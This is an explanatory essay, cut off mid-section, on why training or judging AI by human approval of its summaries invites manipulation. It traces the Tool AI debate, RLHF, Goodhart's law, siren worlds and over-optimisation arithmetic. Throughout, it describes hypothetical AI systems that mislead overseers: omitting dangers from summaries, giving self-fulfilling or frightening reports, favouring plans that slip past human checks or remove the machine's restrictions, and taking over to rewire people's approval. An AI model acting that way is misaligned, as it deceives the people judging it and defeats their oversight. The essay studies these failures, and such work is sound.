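# Human approval as an optimisation target: how judging AI by reactions to its summaries invites manipulation

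## Tool AI, and how human approval becomes a training target

AI developers need a way to score a system's outputs, both to choose among them and to train the system to produce better ones. One way is to check the outcome, meaning what actually happens or whether an answer is correct, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Another is to show the output to a person and record their reaction. A favourable reaction, or approval, can be a rating, a preference between two answers, a thumbs-up or consent to a plan. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or a simulation of either.

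Approval is quick to collect and is usually related to quality. But a judge reacts to what they see, so an output can win approval by being good or by just looking good. Manipulation is the worse case, where an output wins approval by changing or exploiting the judge's beliefs, feelings or view of the facts without improving the outcome. This need not involve a motive, because a procedure that keeps whatever people approve of will keep manipulative outputs along with honest ones if people approve of both.

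This worry is about a decade older than chatbots trained on human ratings. It came out of a dispute over whether a very capable AI should carry out plans or only show them to people.

### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been looking into the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world, and to reshape the world to raise that number. It therefore wanted a theory of how to write a harmless utility function. Karnofsky thought the institute was overlooking a safer kind of machine. He debated this with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the institute's side, in a phone call and then over six weeks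 of email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Karnofsky's model for Tool AI was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the software returns directions and a map of the route. A user who dislikes the route can add a constraint and get another. The software doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects it to one.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky defined tools and agents as two-step processes. A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D, and (2) summarises that calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely intermediate effects and which other actions also score well. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out A. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool's second step wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and that nearly all existing software allowed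 this. He also distinguished the tool from an "oracle AI", which he understood as an agent that its makers have confined and forced to answer questions. A tool in his sense has no wants, so he saw no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive.

Suppose a town council asks such a system to plan a bridge, and the system presents its plan in a one-page summary. Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a few lines of pseudocode (a program in outline, for people to read) that show how the system would produce that summary.

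- `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program turns the council's request into a scoring rule, for instance one that favours a bridge which stands for a century, takes lorries and stays within budget. Karnofsky assumed no more than a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants.
- `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` The program goes through a fixed list of candidate plans, one at a time.
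- `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` For each plan it predicts what would follow if somebody built it. The data are fixed too, though there are more of them than any person could read. Karnofsky thought that only this function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.
- `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` The scoring rule gives the predicted outcome a number.
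- `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` When a plan beats the best one so far, the program stores the new plan and its score in place of the old ones.
- `report($leading_action);` After the last candidate, the program displays the winner. Karnofsky pictured an interface that breaks the plan into its parts and lets the user look up predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

The program scores a plan by its predicted outcome, and it finishes scoring before it writes anything for the council. Whether the page describing the plan is candid or slick therefore has no effect on the plan's score. If a real system worked like this, Karnofsky's confidence about step 2 would have a solid basis, because nothing in the program selects for a page that people like.

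Tallinn was not persuaded. He worried about `prediction_function`, which he compared to a rug with all the potential problems underneath it. Near the end of the exchange, he named "giving manipulative answers" as one of the side effects the tool must not have. He put the chance of the favourable scenario, in which the first AGI is a tool, it has no such side effects, and nobody uses it to create another kind of AGI, below 10%. Karnofsky granted that a tool would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, and that turning it into an agent by adding a loop around it was "probably though not definitely" trivial.

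Neither man said much about `report`. For a driving route the display hardly matters, since a line on a map leaves little room for persuasion and the driver soon finds out whether the road is there. A bridge is harder, because somebody has to decide what makes a good summary of it. The published replies took up this problem. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) warned against judging answers by people's reactions to a summary, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued more generally that planning systems have hidden "gotchas" too.

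### Outcome, informed judgement and reaction

The council's system could be scored on whether the bridge stands, carries the traffic and costs as much as predicted. These are the outcomes the town cares about, but they take decades to measure, and by then the town has already spent the money.

The system could also be scored on the judgement that a fully informed person would give, such as an engineer who has read and understood every calculation and soil survey behind the page and has unlimited time. That judgement can still be wrong about the outcome if the bridge deck sways in a way that no engineer has yet described. It is also partly hypothetical, since real reviewers only approximate it, some more closely than others. If the system itself supplies the explanations, it is hard to tell whether it is informing the engineer or persuading them. Still, a fully informed engineer would know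 the facts that the page leaves out.

The plan could instead be scored on the reaction of the actual councillors, who have read only a one-page summary. Suppose one pier would stand on gravel that a large flood would wash away, and the page gives the price, the opening date and an attractive drawing but doesn't mention the gravel. The councillors approve a plan that the informed engineer would reject, and a flood eventually undermines the pier. A sound plan can also lose because its summary is dull or opens with the cost.

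Of these scores, only the councillors' reaction can change with the report's wording while the plan and everything known about it stay the same. It is also the only score available by lunchtime, so it becomes a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the outcome one cares about. Using it in Karnofsky's program takes a small edit to the scoring line, which sets `$utility` to the council's predicted reaction to the report on each plan. The program then searches over combinations of plan and report and keeps the one with the best predicted reaction, so a plan scores higher if its report leaves out the gravel.

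### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models brought this kind of scoring rule into ordinary use. After its first training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and developers usually fine-tune it on answers people wrote as demonstrations. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness, no single answer is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those comparisons.

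The developer first collects human judgments by showing annotators a prompt and two responses and asking them to pick the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public data set, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, which was also the more up-to-date one. The choice alone does not show how much the name mattered to the annotator and how much the courteous advice did.

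The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the standard assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers often take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score. Liu and colleagues describe $r$ as the unobserved quality of a response, but the formula's only evidence of that quality is what annotators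 chose. If annotators reliably prefer confident wording, it raises $r$ whether or not the answers are right.

Last, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average over prompts:

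$$\text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \tau \times (\text{distance from the starting model})$$

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved during this stage, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses of the reward model while its answers get no better. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly, but their evidence about what is good is still a record of what people preferred.

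For the bridge, RLHF would mean showing annotators many pairs of one-page summaries, fitting a model to their choices, and training the system to write summaries that score highly under that model, all without anyone building a bridge.

The effect of training on human approval depends on who gives it. Annotators are paid and usually follow written guidelines, on prompts that mostly come from other people. The developer can tell them to check facts, measure how often they agree and drop the careless ones. But annotators have little stake in the answer, often know little about the subject, and may never learn what happened next. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is reacting to an answer to their own question, and sometimes knows things no annotator could, such as whether the suggested code ran. But most users give no feedback, those who do follow no guidelines, and the click tends to record how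 the answer felt at that moment. For example, a councillor who wants a bridge before the next election will be glad to read that the gravel is fine. The system also talks to the users who judge it, sometimes over months, so if it is trained on their feedback, it can raise its score by influencing them. It has much less opportunity to influence an annotator who sees only one exchange.

### Goodhart's law

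Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. In the bridge example, a clear and convincing page is decent evidence of a good plan when engineers write it in the ordinary course of work, because careful engineers tend to produce both. But if a system generates a million pages and keeps the one the council likes best, thousands of the pages will be clear, so the winner will increasingly stand out for other things that sway the council. Some of these, such as leaving out the gravel or understating the cost, make for a worse bridge. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the outcome stalls or falls.

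RLHF uses the annotator's choice as a proxy for the outcome and the reward model as a proxy for the annotator, and training can over-optimise against either. Over-optimising against the reward model may produce text that scores well but that people dislike on sight, so a new round of human ratings will reveal the problem. If training over-optimises against the annotators, people like the text even though the bridge is bad, and more ratings of the same kind will only confirm the high score. The distance penalty limits how far training can go in either case, but it contains no information about the outcome.

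### The tool forecast in 2026

Karnofsky also predicted that AGI would arrive as a tool unless something forced it to be otherwise, since nearly every existing program could already run that way. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted the reverse, arguing that systems that act for themselves would be more capable and worth more money. In a forum thread 11 years after Karnofsky's post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought that Gwern was winning in the end.

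Events since then have supported Gwern's argument. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a couple of years ago the public could get AI models only as question-and-answer chatbots, whereas the company's current products write and run code, manage files and work across several applications. Anthropic sells these agents, but surveys of software developers also suggest that agent use is growing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the figure at 59%.

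Yet agents still give people short summaries to approve. Midway through a task, a coding agent will often stop, describe a command it proposes to run, and wait for permission. At that moment it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decides based on its description. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The sample was not representative, and the developers were reporting their own habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, who found agent-written code hard to review. They did part of their oversight before the agent started, by working out a plan with it. Afterwards, some took passing tests as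 a guarantee that the code was correct, although the paper also cites research on patches that pass their tests and still do not work. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this habit is, but they do show that some skilled developers rely on a proxy even when they can read the code itself.

A developer's click on "approve" becomes a training target when a company logs such clicks and fits a reward model to them. That model can then predict which descriptions get permission.

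## The argument from the tool-AI debate

Stuart Armstrong argued against judging a machine by reactions to its descriptions long before coding agents began asking for permission. In *Tools versus agents*, he started from Karnofsky's tool AI and also assumed that it is superintelligent and has no objectives except those people give it. He then asked how people would use it.

### From the plan to its summary

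His example is a request to prevent human suffering. Tools look safe if we imagine that the machine comes up with two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures every disease. An agent might carry out the first, but a tool would print both and people would pick the second.

Armstrong expected a real list to be much longer and much less helpful. It might start with dozens of ways to kill everybody (plagues, nuclear weapons, nanobots), followed by as many ways to lobotomise everybody, and then combinations of the two. The good plan might not appear at all. He didn't see this as a flaw in the tool, because people could see from such a list that the machine had misinterpreted what they wanted, then adjust it and ask again. After a few rounds, something usable might come near the top. But this only works if people understand the entries and can read them safely.

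He thought understanding was the harder requirement. The most efficient plan will be a list of steps such as implementing an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, or more likely a long sequence of typed commands. The words "kill all humans" will not appear in it, and nobody can see from the steps where they lead. People who think they are choosing between plans are therefore choosing between the machine's descriptions of them. The town council is in the same position if the full plan for its bridge runs to thousands of pages of calculations.

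Somebody therefore has to tell the machine what makes a good summary. Armstrong wanted one that is reasonably accurate, leaves out irrelevant detail and does not seduce people into going ahead. A hypothetical human outside the universe, who could watch the whole future unfold, should agree with it. Turning this into a rule for a machine is so hard that he called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". The rule plays the same role as an agent's utility function, and a mistake in it can be just as bad.

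To show how bad, he took a rule that sounds reasonable, that a summary is good if humans in the future would agree that it was good. Any of these plans might then come first:

- a plan to kill all humans, which the machine summarises as "cure all humans";
- a plan to lobotomise all humans, with the same summary;
- a plan to turn the tool into an agent that takes over the world and rewires human minds to agree that the summary was good, which the machine summarises as a cure for everyone, plus a pony each.

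Armstrong said only that the result depends on how the designers define "agree", but a few possible definitions show why. If agreement means that nobody objects, the first plan passes because nobody is left to object. If it means that people say yes when asked, lobotomy may be enough. If it means that they sincerely believe the summary was good, the third plan passes because it produces that belief. A stricter definition rules out the cruder plans but leaves the more elaborate ones. Armstrong claimed more generally that a machine is open to plans like these whenever it judges its answer by some human reaction to its summary.

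In all three examples, carrying out the plan changes the people whose later opinion decides the score. The councillors, however, vote before construction begins, so a plan can win them over only through what the page leads them to believe. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers is in much the same position. Armstrong's argument applies to both in a milder form. The plan need not tamper with anybody, because a page can please readers who don't know what it leaves out.

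An obvious fix is to have the tool write several summaries and let people choose the best. Armstrong replied that people can't do this because they don't know what is being summarised. Suppose one summary mentions gravel under a pier and another doesn't. A councillor who has never seen the soil survey can't tell whether the gravel is a danger that the second summary leaves out or a harmless detail. Developers could train the tool on toy problems where people know the right description, but that would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect humanity's whole future.

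This left him with spot checks, which he rated "better than a free agent AI, but hardly weighty as a security measure". That judgment depends heavily on his assumptions. Checking one summary in a hundred offers little protection if a single misleading one can end the world. But when a system writes thousands of ordinary summaries a day, checking at that rate gives a fair estimate of how often they mislead, as long as the checker can get at the facts behind them.

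The designers could also define a good summary objectively, without relying on human reactions. Armstrong objected that anything missing from the definition, such as the importance of human autonomy, "will get ruthlessly suppressed". This is the standard difficulty of writing a harmless utility function, a task Karnofsky had hoped the tool would make unnecessary.

### Plans that count on their readers

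*Tools versus agents* also considers a machine whose predictions include how people will respond to its list of plans. To predict what follows from a plan, the machine has to predict whether anybody will adopt it, which depends on what else is on the list. It may change the list, predict the new reaction and change the list again. Armstrong suggested that the only stable result might be a list with one entry, so seductive that its readers feel compelled to take it. If nobody would adopt a plan, its description never has to match anything that happens, so the machine could describe it in any way. He offered this as a possibility and did not try to derive it.

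Armstrong had a firmer argument about plans that people can stop. If a plan began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on through the population, an agent could start on it without help. A tool would need people to carry it out, and they would grow suspicious after the second death, even if the plan were obscurely worded. The plan would fail, so a machine that predicts correctly would rank it low. Armstrong counted this as a real difference between tools and agents. But by the same reasoning, the machine would give a higher rank to plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late. It would also favour plans that use the most capable resource available, the machine itself, for instance by removing its restrictions or bringing people back to it for more advice.

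This part of the argument holds even if the machine doesn't aim at approval. The machine ranks plans by whether they reach the goal, and a plan fails if people reject it. An attractive description can therefore raise a plan's outcome score too, if the score accounts for whether people go along with the plan. Armstrong concluded that the tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and he preferred to work on oracles, whose designers at least knew that they were dealing with something dangerous.

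In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen took up Armstrong's point and added that people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. If he is right, a long run of good summaries makes people more likely to miss a bad one.

### Yudkowsky's four components

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* starts with four components of Karnofsky's program that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had yet said how they would work. One understands what the user wants, another predicts the consequences of actions, a third finds a plan without trying every possibility, and the last explains the plan to the user.

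Karnofsky's code loops over all possible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't do this. A designer would start with a method such as A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. Faster variants no longer guarantee the shortest route, only one whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. For problems much harder than driving, he expected the answer to depend on both the scoring rule and which answers the search can easily reach. Two planners with identical goals could therefore recommend different bridges to the council, and the council could not learn why by reading the scoring rule.

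The explaining component worried him too. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and check, but the explanation would then add little to the evidence. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, users will want the scoring rule to require understandable plans. The explanation then becomes part of what the program optimises, and the designers have to decide what it should achieve.

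Yudkowsky borrowed a counterexample from the commenter Viliam_Bur to show how a machine scored on whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs could still manipulate the user. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The patient's belief is accurate only because reading the report leads to the suicide. A truthful report on a treatment that works nine times in ten would have left the patient less certain of the outcome. Later researchers tried to prevent such self-fulfilling answers by having the system predict what would happen if nobody read them.

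If the designers score the explanation on how good the end result is, it can score well without being true. The machine might tell the council that the old bridge is about to collapse, because frightened councillors will vote for the new one. If the scoring rule captures what the town wants, the town gets a good bridge, though its councillors have been misled. If the rule is wrong, the councillors have also lost their chance to notice the mistake. If the designers instead score the explanation on how happy the user is, Yudkowsky expected that the machine would be pushed towards talking the user into taking drugs. A thumbs-up button that mostly records how an answer felt is closest to this last target.

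He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but does not yet specify a program. He did not claim that any particular one of these failures was certain. The case of the good result matters most for comparing outcome with approval, because there the designers did choose an outcome. They still get manipulation, since the score rewards outcomes that the report achieves by misleading its reader. Scoring on outcomes removes the incentive to please people for its own sake, but not the incentive to use their beliefs to bring about the outcome.

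### Looking inside the planner

The first comment under Armstrong's post *Tools versus agents* challenged the idea that people have to depend on a summary. The commenter suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a transparent tool, much less powerful than Armstrong's. The commenter noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read and debug, and that a system modelled on the human brain would have an inner monologue developers could record. The commenter added that if a machine became too fast or complex to follow, people could monitor a weaker machine that monitored it.

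Another commenter pointed to spam filters. Nobody can make much sense of the individual numbers in one, but engineers know why the method works and what to adjust. The reply was that most machine learning is harder to interpret than these simple statistical filters. With a support vector machine, a standard way of sorting items into two classes, the training problem is well understood, but the boundary it produces can be "unspeakably complicated". People can therefore understand how a method works without knowing why it gave a particular answer, which is what the council needs to know.

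Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed the same question in the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but that the route map lets him understand its predictions, and that software developers have repeatedly built such interfaces. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was a simple case. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. He also mentioned the memory allocations in an ordinary operating system. A person can understand each one, but they happen far too fast to follow, and seeing only the significant ones requires another program to determine which those are. Karnofsky replied that the prize-winners probably did have good interfaces for understanding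 their program's recommendations.

The memory allocations are the better of Yudkowsky's two examples, because they show a problem that remains even when the machine is perfectly readable. A person with ten minutes and a million readable lines still depends on whatever picks out the hundred lines to read. The chain of monitors has a similar problem, since each monitor passes on a selection of what it saw and somebody has to decide what counts as a good selection. The chain can still help if monitoring is easier than planning, because developers can then test the weaker machine in ways they can't test the stronger one. Yudkowsky meant to keep parts of his AI designs understandable, and guessed that doing so might account for 30% of the total trouble.

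When a machine can check an answer, nobody needs a summary to judge it. One commenter on Armstrong's post described a system that has to prove or disprove a mathematical statement from a given set of axioms. Its score is $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of computing steps it takes to produce a correct answer. The score doesn't depend on a reader's reaction, and the system knows nothing about the world that it could use to influence a reader. Another commenter answered that a system confined to abstract mathematics would not change the world, and that it would become useful, and eventually dangerous, as people gave it facts about physics, the Earth and human beings. But some of the danger comes from people's reliance on summaries. A computer can check some of a bridge planner's claims, such as whether a beam will bear a given load, about as impartially as it checks a proof, even though the planner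 knows a lot of physics. The councillors still depend on the planner's summary for whatever such checks don't cover.

### Reporting without persuading

A second objection accepts that people depend on the report but denies that the machine has any reason to shape it to suit them. It came up when Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *Tools versus agents*, wrote that much of a plan's value depends on how the machine's operators receive it, since their judgement decides most of what happens next. He thought this might lead the machine to seductive plans, or might make its plans more reasonable, because a plan to kill everyone is useless if the operators will refuse it.

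His opponent answered that a tool doesn't try to make anything happen by producing its output. It looks for the plans that would give the highest value of some measure P, and then "just cares about correctly reporting" them. They eventually agreed that their disagreement was about how P depends on the plan. If P measures what would happen once somebody carried out the plan, the score doesn't include the effect of printing it. But printing the plan becomes an action if P measures anything about how operators respond to seeing it, and the machine is then ranking actions by their effects. Nesov added that the first kind of measure may be harder to specify, because the natural way to explain why a plan is good is to point to its results.

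Their example was also a bridge. On Armstrong's version, the opponent suggested, the machine picks a list such that, if the operators read it and choose a plan from it, a sturdy bridge will be built. On the plain version, it picks the plan that would make the sturdiest bridge if someone built it. Only the first version gives a page credit for keeping nervous councillors from cancelling the project, because the second scores the plan alone.

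Karnofsky's original program belongs to the plain version, as he made explicit in his comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. To be precise about the idea, he described how to run AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a tool. The program would compute the best policy, print it using "some fixed algorithm" not driven by a utility function, and answer questions about the policy's effects in the same fixed way. People would look at the results, adjust the program until the policy appeared safe and desirable, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

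Yudkowsky had two answers. First, AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input and may represent the world in terms no person would recognise, so it contains no ready-made list of consequences to print. Second, even with a more readable machine, any action has far too many consequences to list, so a printing routine has to pick out the ones people care about. He imagined a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. Unless the routine accounts for the value people place on music, it may not describe this as an effect. He suspected that choosing words a listener will understand always involves reasoning about how those words will affect the listener.

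This shows that a good explainer needs a model of its reader, but not that its score has to rise when the reader says yes. An engineer who writes for the council can consider what councillors know and care about without caring how they vote. A fixed printing routine may well omit the gravel, but it would do so by accident and would be just as likely to omit good news. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every tool must become manipulative, but it doesn't resolve the concern about tools whose developers score their reports on people's reactions.

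Karnofsky's procedure, however, brings those reactions back in at a later step, because its developers keep adjusting the program until the policy appears safe. Which version they keep therefore depends on how the policy looks to them. If they make only a handful of adjustments and ask searching questions each time, this selects only weakly for appearances and is probably harmless. If a company made thousands of adjustments and kept those whose reports users rated best, the printing routine would still contain no utility function, but it would be the product of a long search for reports that people like.

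### Noticing and correcting

One reply is that if a system keeps producing manipulative plans, someone will eventually notice, and the developers can then penalise such plans. On this view, a misleading report may rank first for a while but will not stay there. Armstrong relied on the same process when he said that people could refine the machine after reading a bad first list, and when he granted that they would abandon a plan after the second death.

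Correction works on the manipulation that people notice. If councillors discover that the last three reports understated the cost, they can demand better figures, and the developers can make the system supply them. But the new rule penalises only the kind of understatement the councillors caught. A report that hides the same cost in a maintenance contract scores as well as before, so a machine that searches for high scores will tend to move towards reports of that kind, even though nobody intended it. Repeated correction changes the target from "plans that people approve" to "plans that people approve and have not yet come to regret", which is better but still depends on what people find out.

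Correction helps more the sooner people discover a mistake. A driver learns within minutes that a road has closed, so people would soon stop using a navigation program that invented shortcuts. The council may wait 30 years for the flood that tests its bridge pier. By then the system has written many other reports, and the correction, though finally based on the actual outcome, comes too late for this bridge. Armstrong's catastrophic plans are the extreme case, because people can no longer correct the mistake once they have clear evidence of it. Under his argument about plans that people could stop, a machine that takes correction into account will also rank a plan higher if the correction comes late, which makes the problem worse.

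### Siren worlds

So far the trouble comes from a score that includes people's reactions, either as the goal or as a step towards it. Two years later, Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that a strong enough search can mislead people even if nothing in it predicts their reactions.

He began with an evil machine. Its makers have confined it and forced it to be honest in everything except its choice of which future worlds to present for inspection. People inspect each world using their values, measurements and every other method they have for finding out what is going on, but these checks are far simpler than a whole future world. So the machine looks for a siren world, which passes the inspection and seems irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering at a level of detail no inspector will reach.

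Armstrong then removed the machine from the argument. If an evil designer could find a siren world, that world is already among the possible ones, so a blind search through all of them would find it too. The inspectors can therefore be misled without anyone intending to deceive them, as long as the search covers every possible world and they choose based on what they see.

Armstrong considered the reply that good worlds should outnumber siren worlds, because hiding suffering takes a lot of extra machinery. Even if that is so, he thought there was another danger, which he called a marketing world. A marketing world ranks at the top because it impresses the inspector, though it hides nothing on purpose and doesn't have to be good in any other way. Armstrong asked the reader to imagine two superintelligences whose worlds an outside observer will compare on some known scale. One looks after people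 who are happy and independent, and the other controls puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets will score higher, because truly happy people don't spend their lives demonstrating happiness to a possible observer. Adding layers of inspection changes which world wins but doesn't solve the problem. If a summary filters the worlds first, automated tests follow and a person takes a last look, the search will find a world that passes the summary, passes the tests and seduces the person.

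Together with the exchange over mere reporting, this gives a fairly exact condition for Armstrong's conclusion. Either the score must depend on the effect of showing the output to people, or people must choose by appearance from so many outputs that some misleading ones rank highest. Karnofsky's bridge program meets neither condition, because it uses a plain scoring rule and produces only one report per plan. It would meet the second if the council asked for a million differently worded reports and kept its favourite.

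A commenter objected that nobody can search through universes, so nobody can be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". The reply conceded that a full search was mainly a feature of the proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano that had inspired the post. But people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve it, which would recreate the siren world problem even though they hadn't searched anything themselves. The objection also weakens when people inspect smaller things, such as one-page reports, because a computer can easily generate a million of those but not a million universes.

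The same commenter thought this was just overfitting, an error in which a model learns the accidental quirks of its data. The reply was that the problem comes from searching for what people approve instead of what is good, not from quirks in the data. Manipulating an inspector might even take less data than making a good world. More data usually helps against overfitting, but more approvals from the same inspectors would not help here.

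Armstrong's remedy was to search less. A search for the highest-scoring world selects siren and marketing worlds because they score extremely high, but he expected them to be rare compared with worlds that are merely acceptable. Picking an acceptable world at random, or stopping at the first one found, will therefore probably avoid them. Searching a thousand random worlds is also safe, but is unlikely to find anything worth having, and he guessed that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion. He gave no calculation for either figure. As a compromise, he suggested limiting the search to a few realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, possible worlds. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, provided that none of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

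Settling for an acceptable option protects people only to the extent that most acceptable-looking options are good. A low bar avoids selecting for flattering summaries, but it doesn't help identify good options. If engineers have drawn up the candidate bridges and most are sound, the council does well to take the first one it likes. But if most have a bad pier that the summary doesn't show, the first one it likes probably has one too.

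RLHF meets the first part of the condition by design, because the reward model predicts how a judge will react to an answer. Whether this leads to manipulation depends on how far training searches and whether it reaches misleading answers more easily than good ones. Armstrong did not need to address either question in 2012 because he assumed a superintelligence, which would find a misleading summary if one existed. A weaker system may not find one, or may find that a correct answer is the easiest way to win approval.

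## Mathematical models of the gap between approval and outcome

Whether a system weaker than Armstrong's superintelligence finds a misleading answer depends on how many answers it tries and how badly the judge can go wrong. Some simple arithmetic shows how these interact. Suppose every candidate plan for the bridge has a true value, and the council misjudges each plan by some amount:

$$\text{judged score} = \text{true value} + \text{judging error}$$

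In this model, a council's score for a plan is the plan's true value plus the council's error. Value and error vary independently from plan to plan, each on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The council sees only the score and picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. The winner's score is about 4.6 on average. Since value and error vary equally, half of that is error on average, and the plan is worth about 2.3. The council is unbiased, because its errors average out to zero over all the plans, but a plan is more likely to come first if the council overrated it.

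A plan worth 2.3 is still far better than the average plan, though worse than the plan worth 3.2 that the council could expect if it saw true values. With 10,000 plans, the winner's true value rises to about 2.7. As long as the errors follow this curve, considering more plans leaves the council more disappointed when it learns the winner's true value, but also gets it a better bridge.

If each plan now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being both harmful and persuasive, with a true value of −5 and a judging error of +12, such a plan gets a judged score of 7. Fewer than one in two million ordinary plans score that high, so a persuasive plan almost always wins if the candidates include one. The chance that $N$ candidates include at least one is $1-0.999^N$.

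| Plans compared | Chance that the council picks a harmful plan | Average judged score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.1 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 7.0 | −5.0 |

The judged score keeps rising as the search covers more plans, but the true value peaks at about 1.3, with 40 to 50 plans. Somewhere past 350 plans, the council would do better to pick at random. This is over-optimisation, and experiments with simulated judges have produced curves of the same general shape. It can happen without anyone intending it, as in Armstrong's blind search for siren worlds.

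The result depends on the size of the largest errors. If persuasion added 8 to a harmful plan's score instead of 12, the plan would score 3, and among 1,000 candidates some ordinary plan would almost certainly beat it. A longer search would then protect the council from choosing a harmful plan. Distrusting every score equally would not change the council's choice. If it halved every score, it would know what to expect from an ordinary winner, but the ranking would stay the same.

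Large errors are most likely where a score ignores something important. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace them to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. Strong optimisation also produces unusual answers, of which the evaluator has seen few examples. They call the resulting exploitation an "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such limits. The bridge arithmetic supports a weaker claim. An evaluator that loses information will make errors, but whether a longer search worsens the outcome depends on how large those errors get and how often they favour bad plans.

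### A judge who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF selects for under partial observability, when the judge sees only part of what the system did. Their system passes through a sequence of states $s$. The true return $G(s)$ is the total reward those states deserve by the judge's own values. But the judge sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and has to guess which sequence produced it. The perceived return is the average of the true returns of all the sequences the judge considers possible, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is:

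$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $B$ is the judge's belief. The probability that the judge prefers one log to another follows the usual RLHF formula, with perceived returns in place of true ones. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for how the system acts. Its average true return is $J(\pi)$, and its average perceived return is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policies with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, provided that each state always produces the same observation.

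The judge overestimates some sequences and underestimates others. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount of overestimation under a policy and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average amount of underestimation. Two kinds of failure follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

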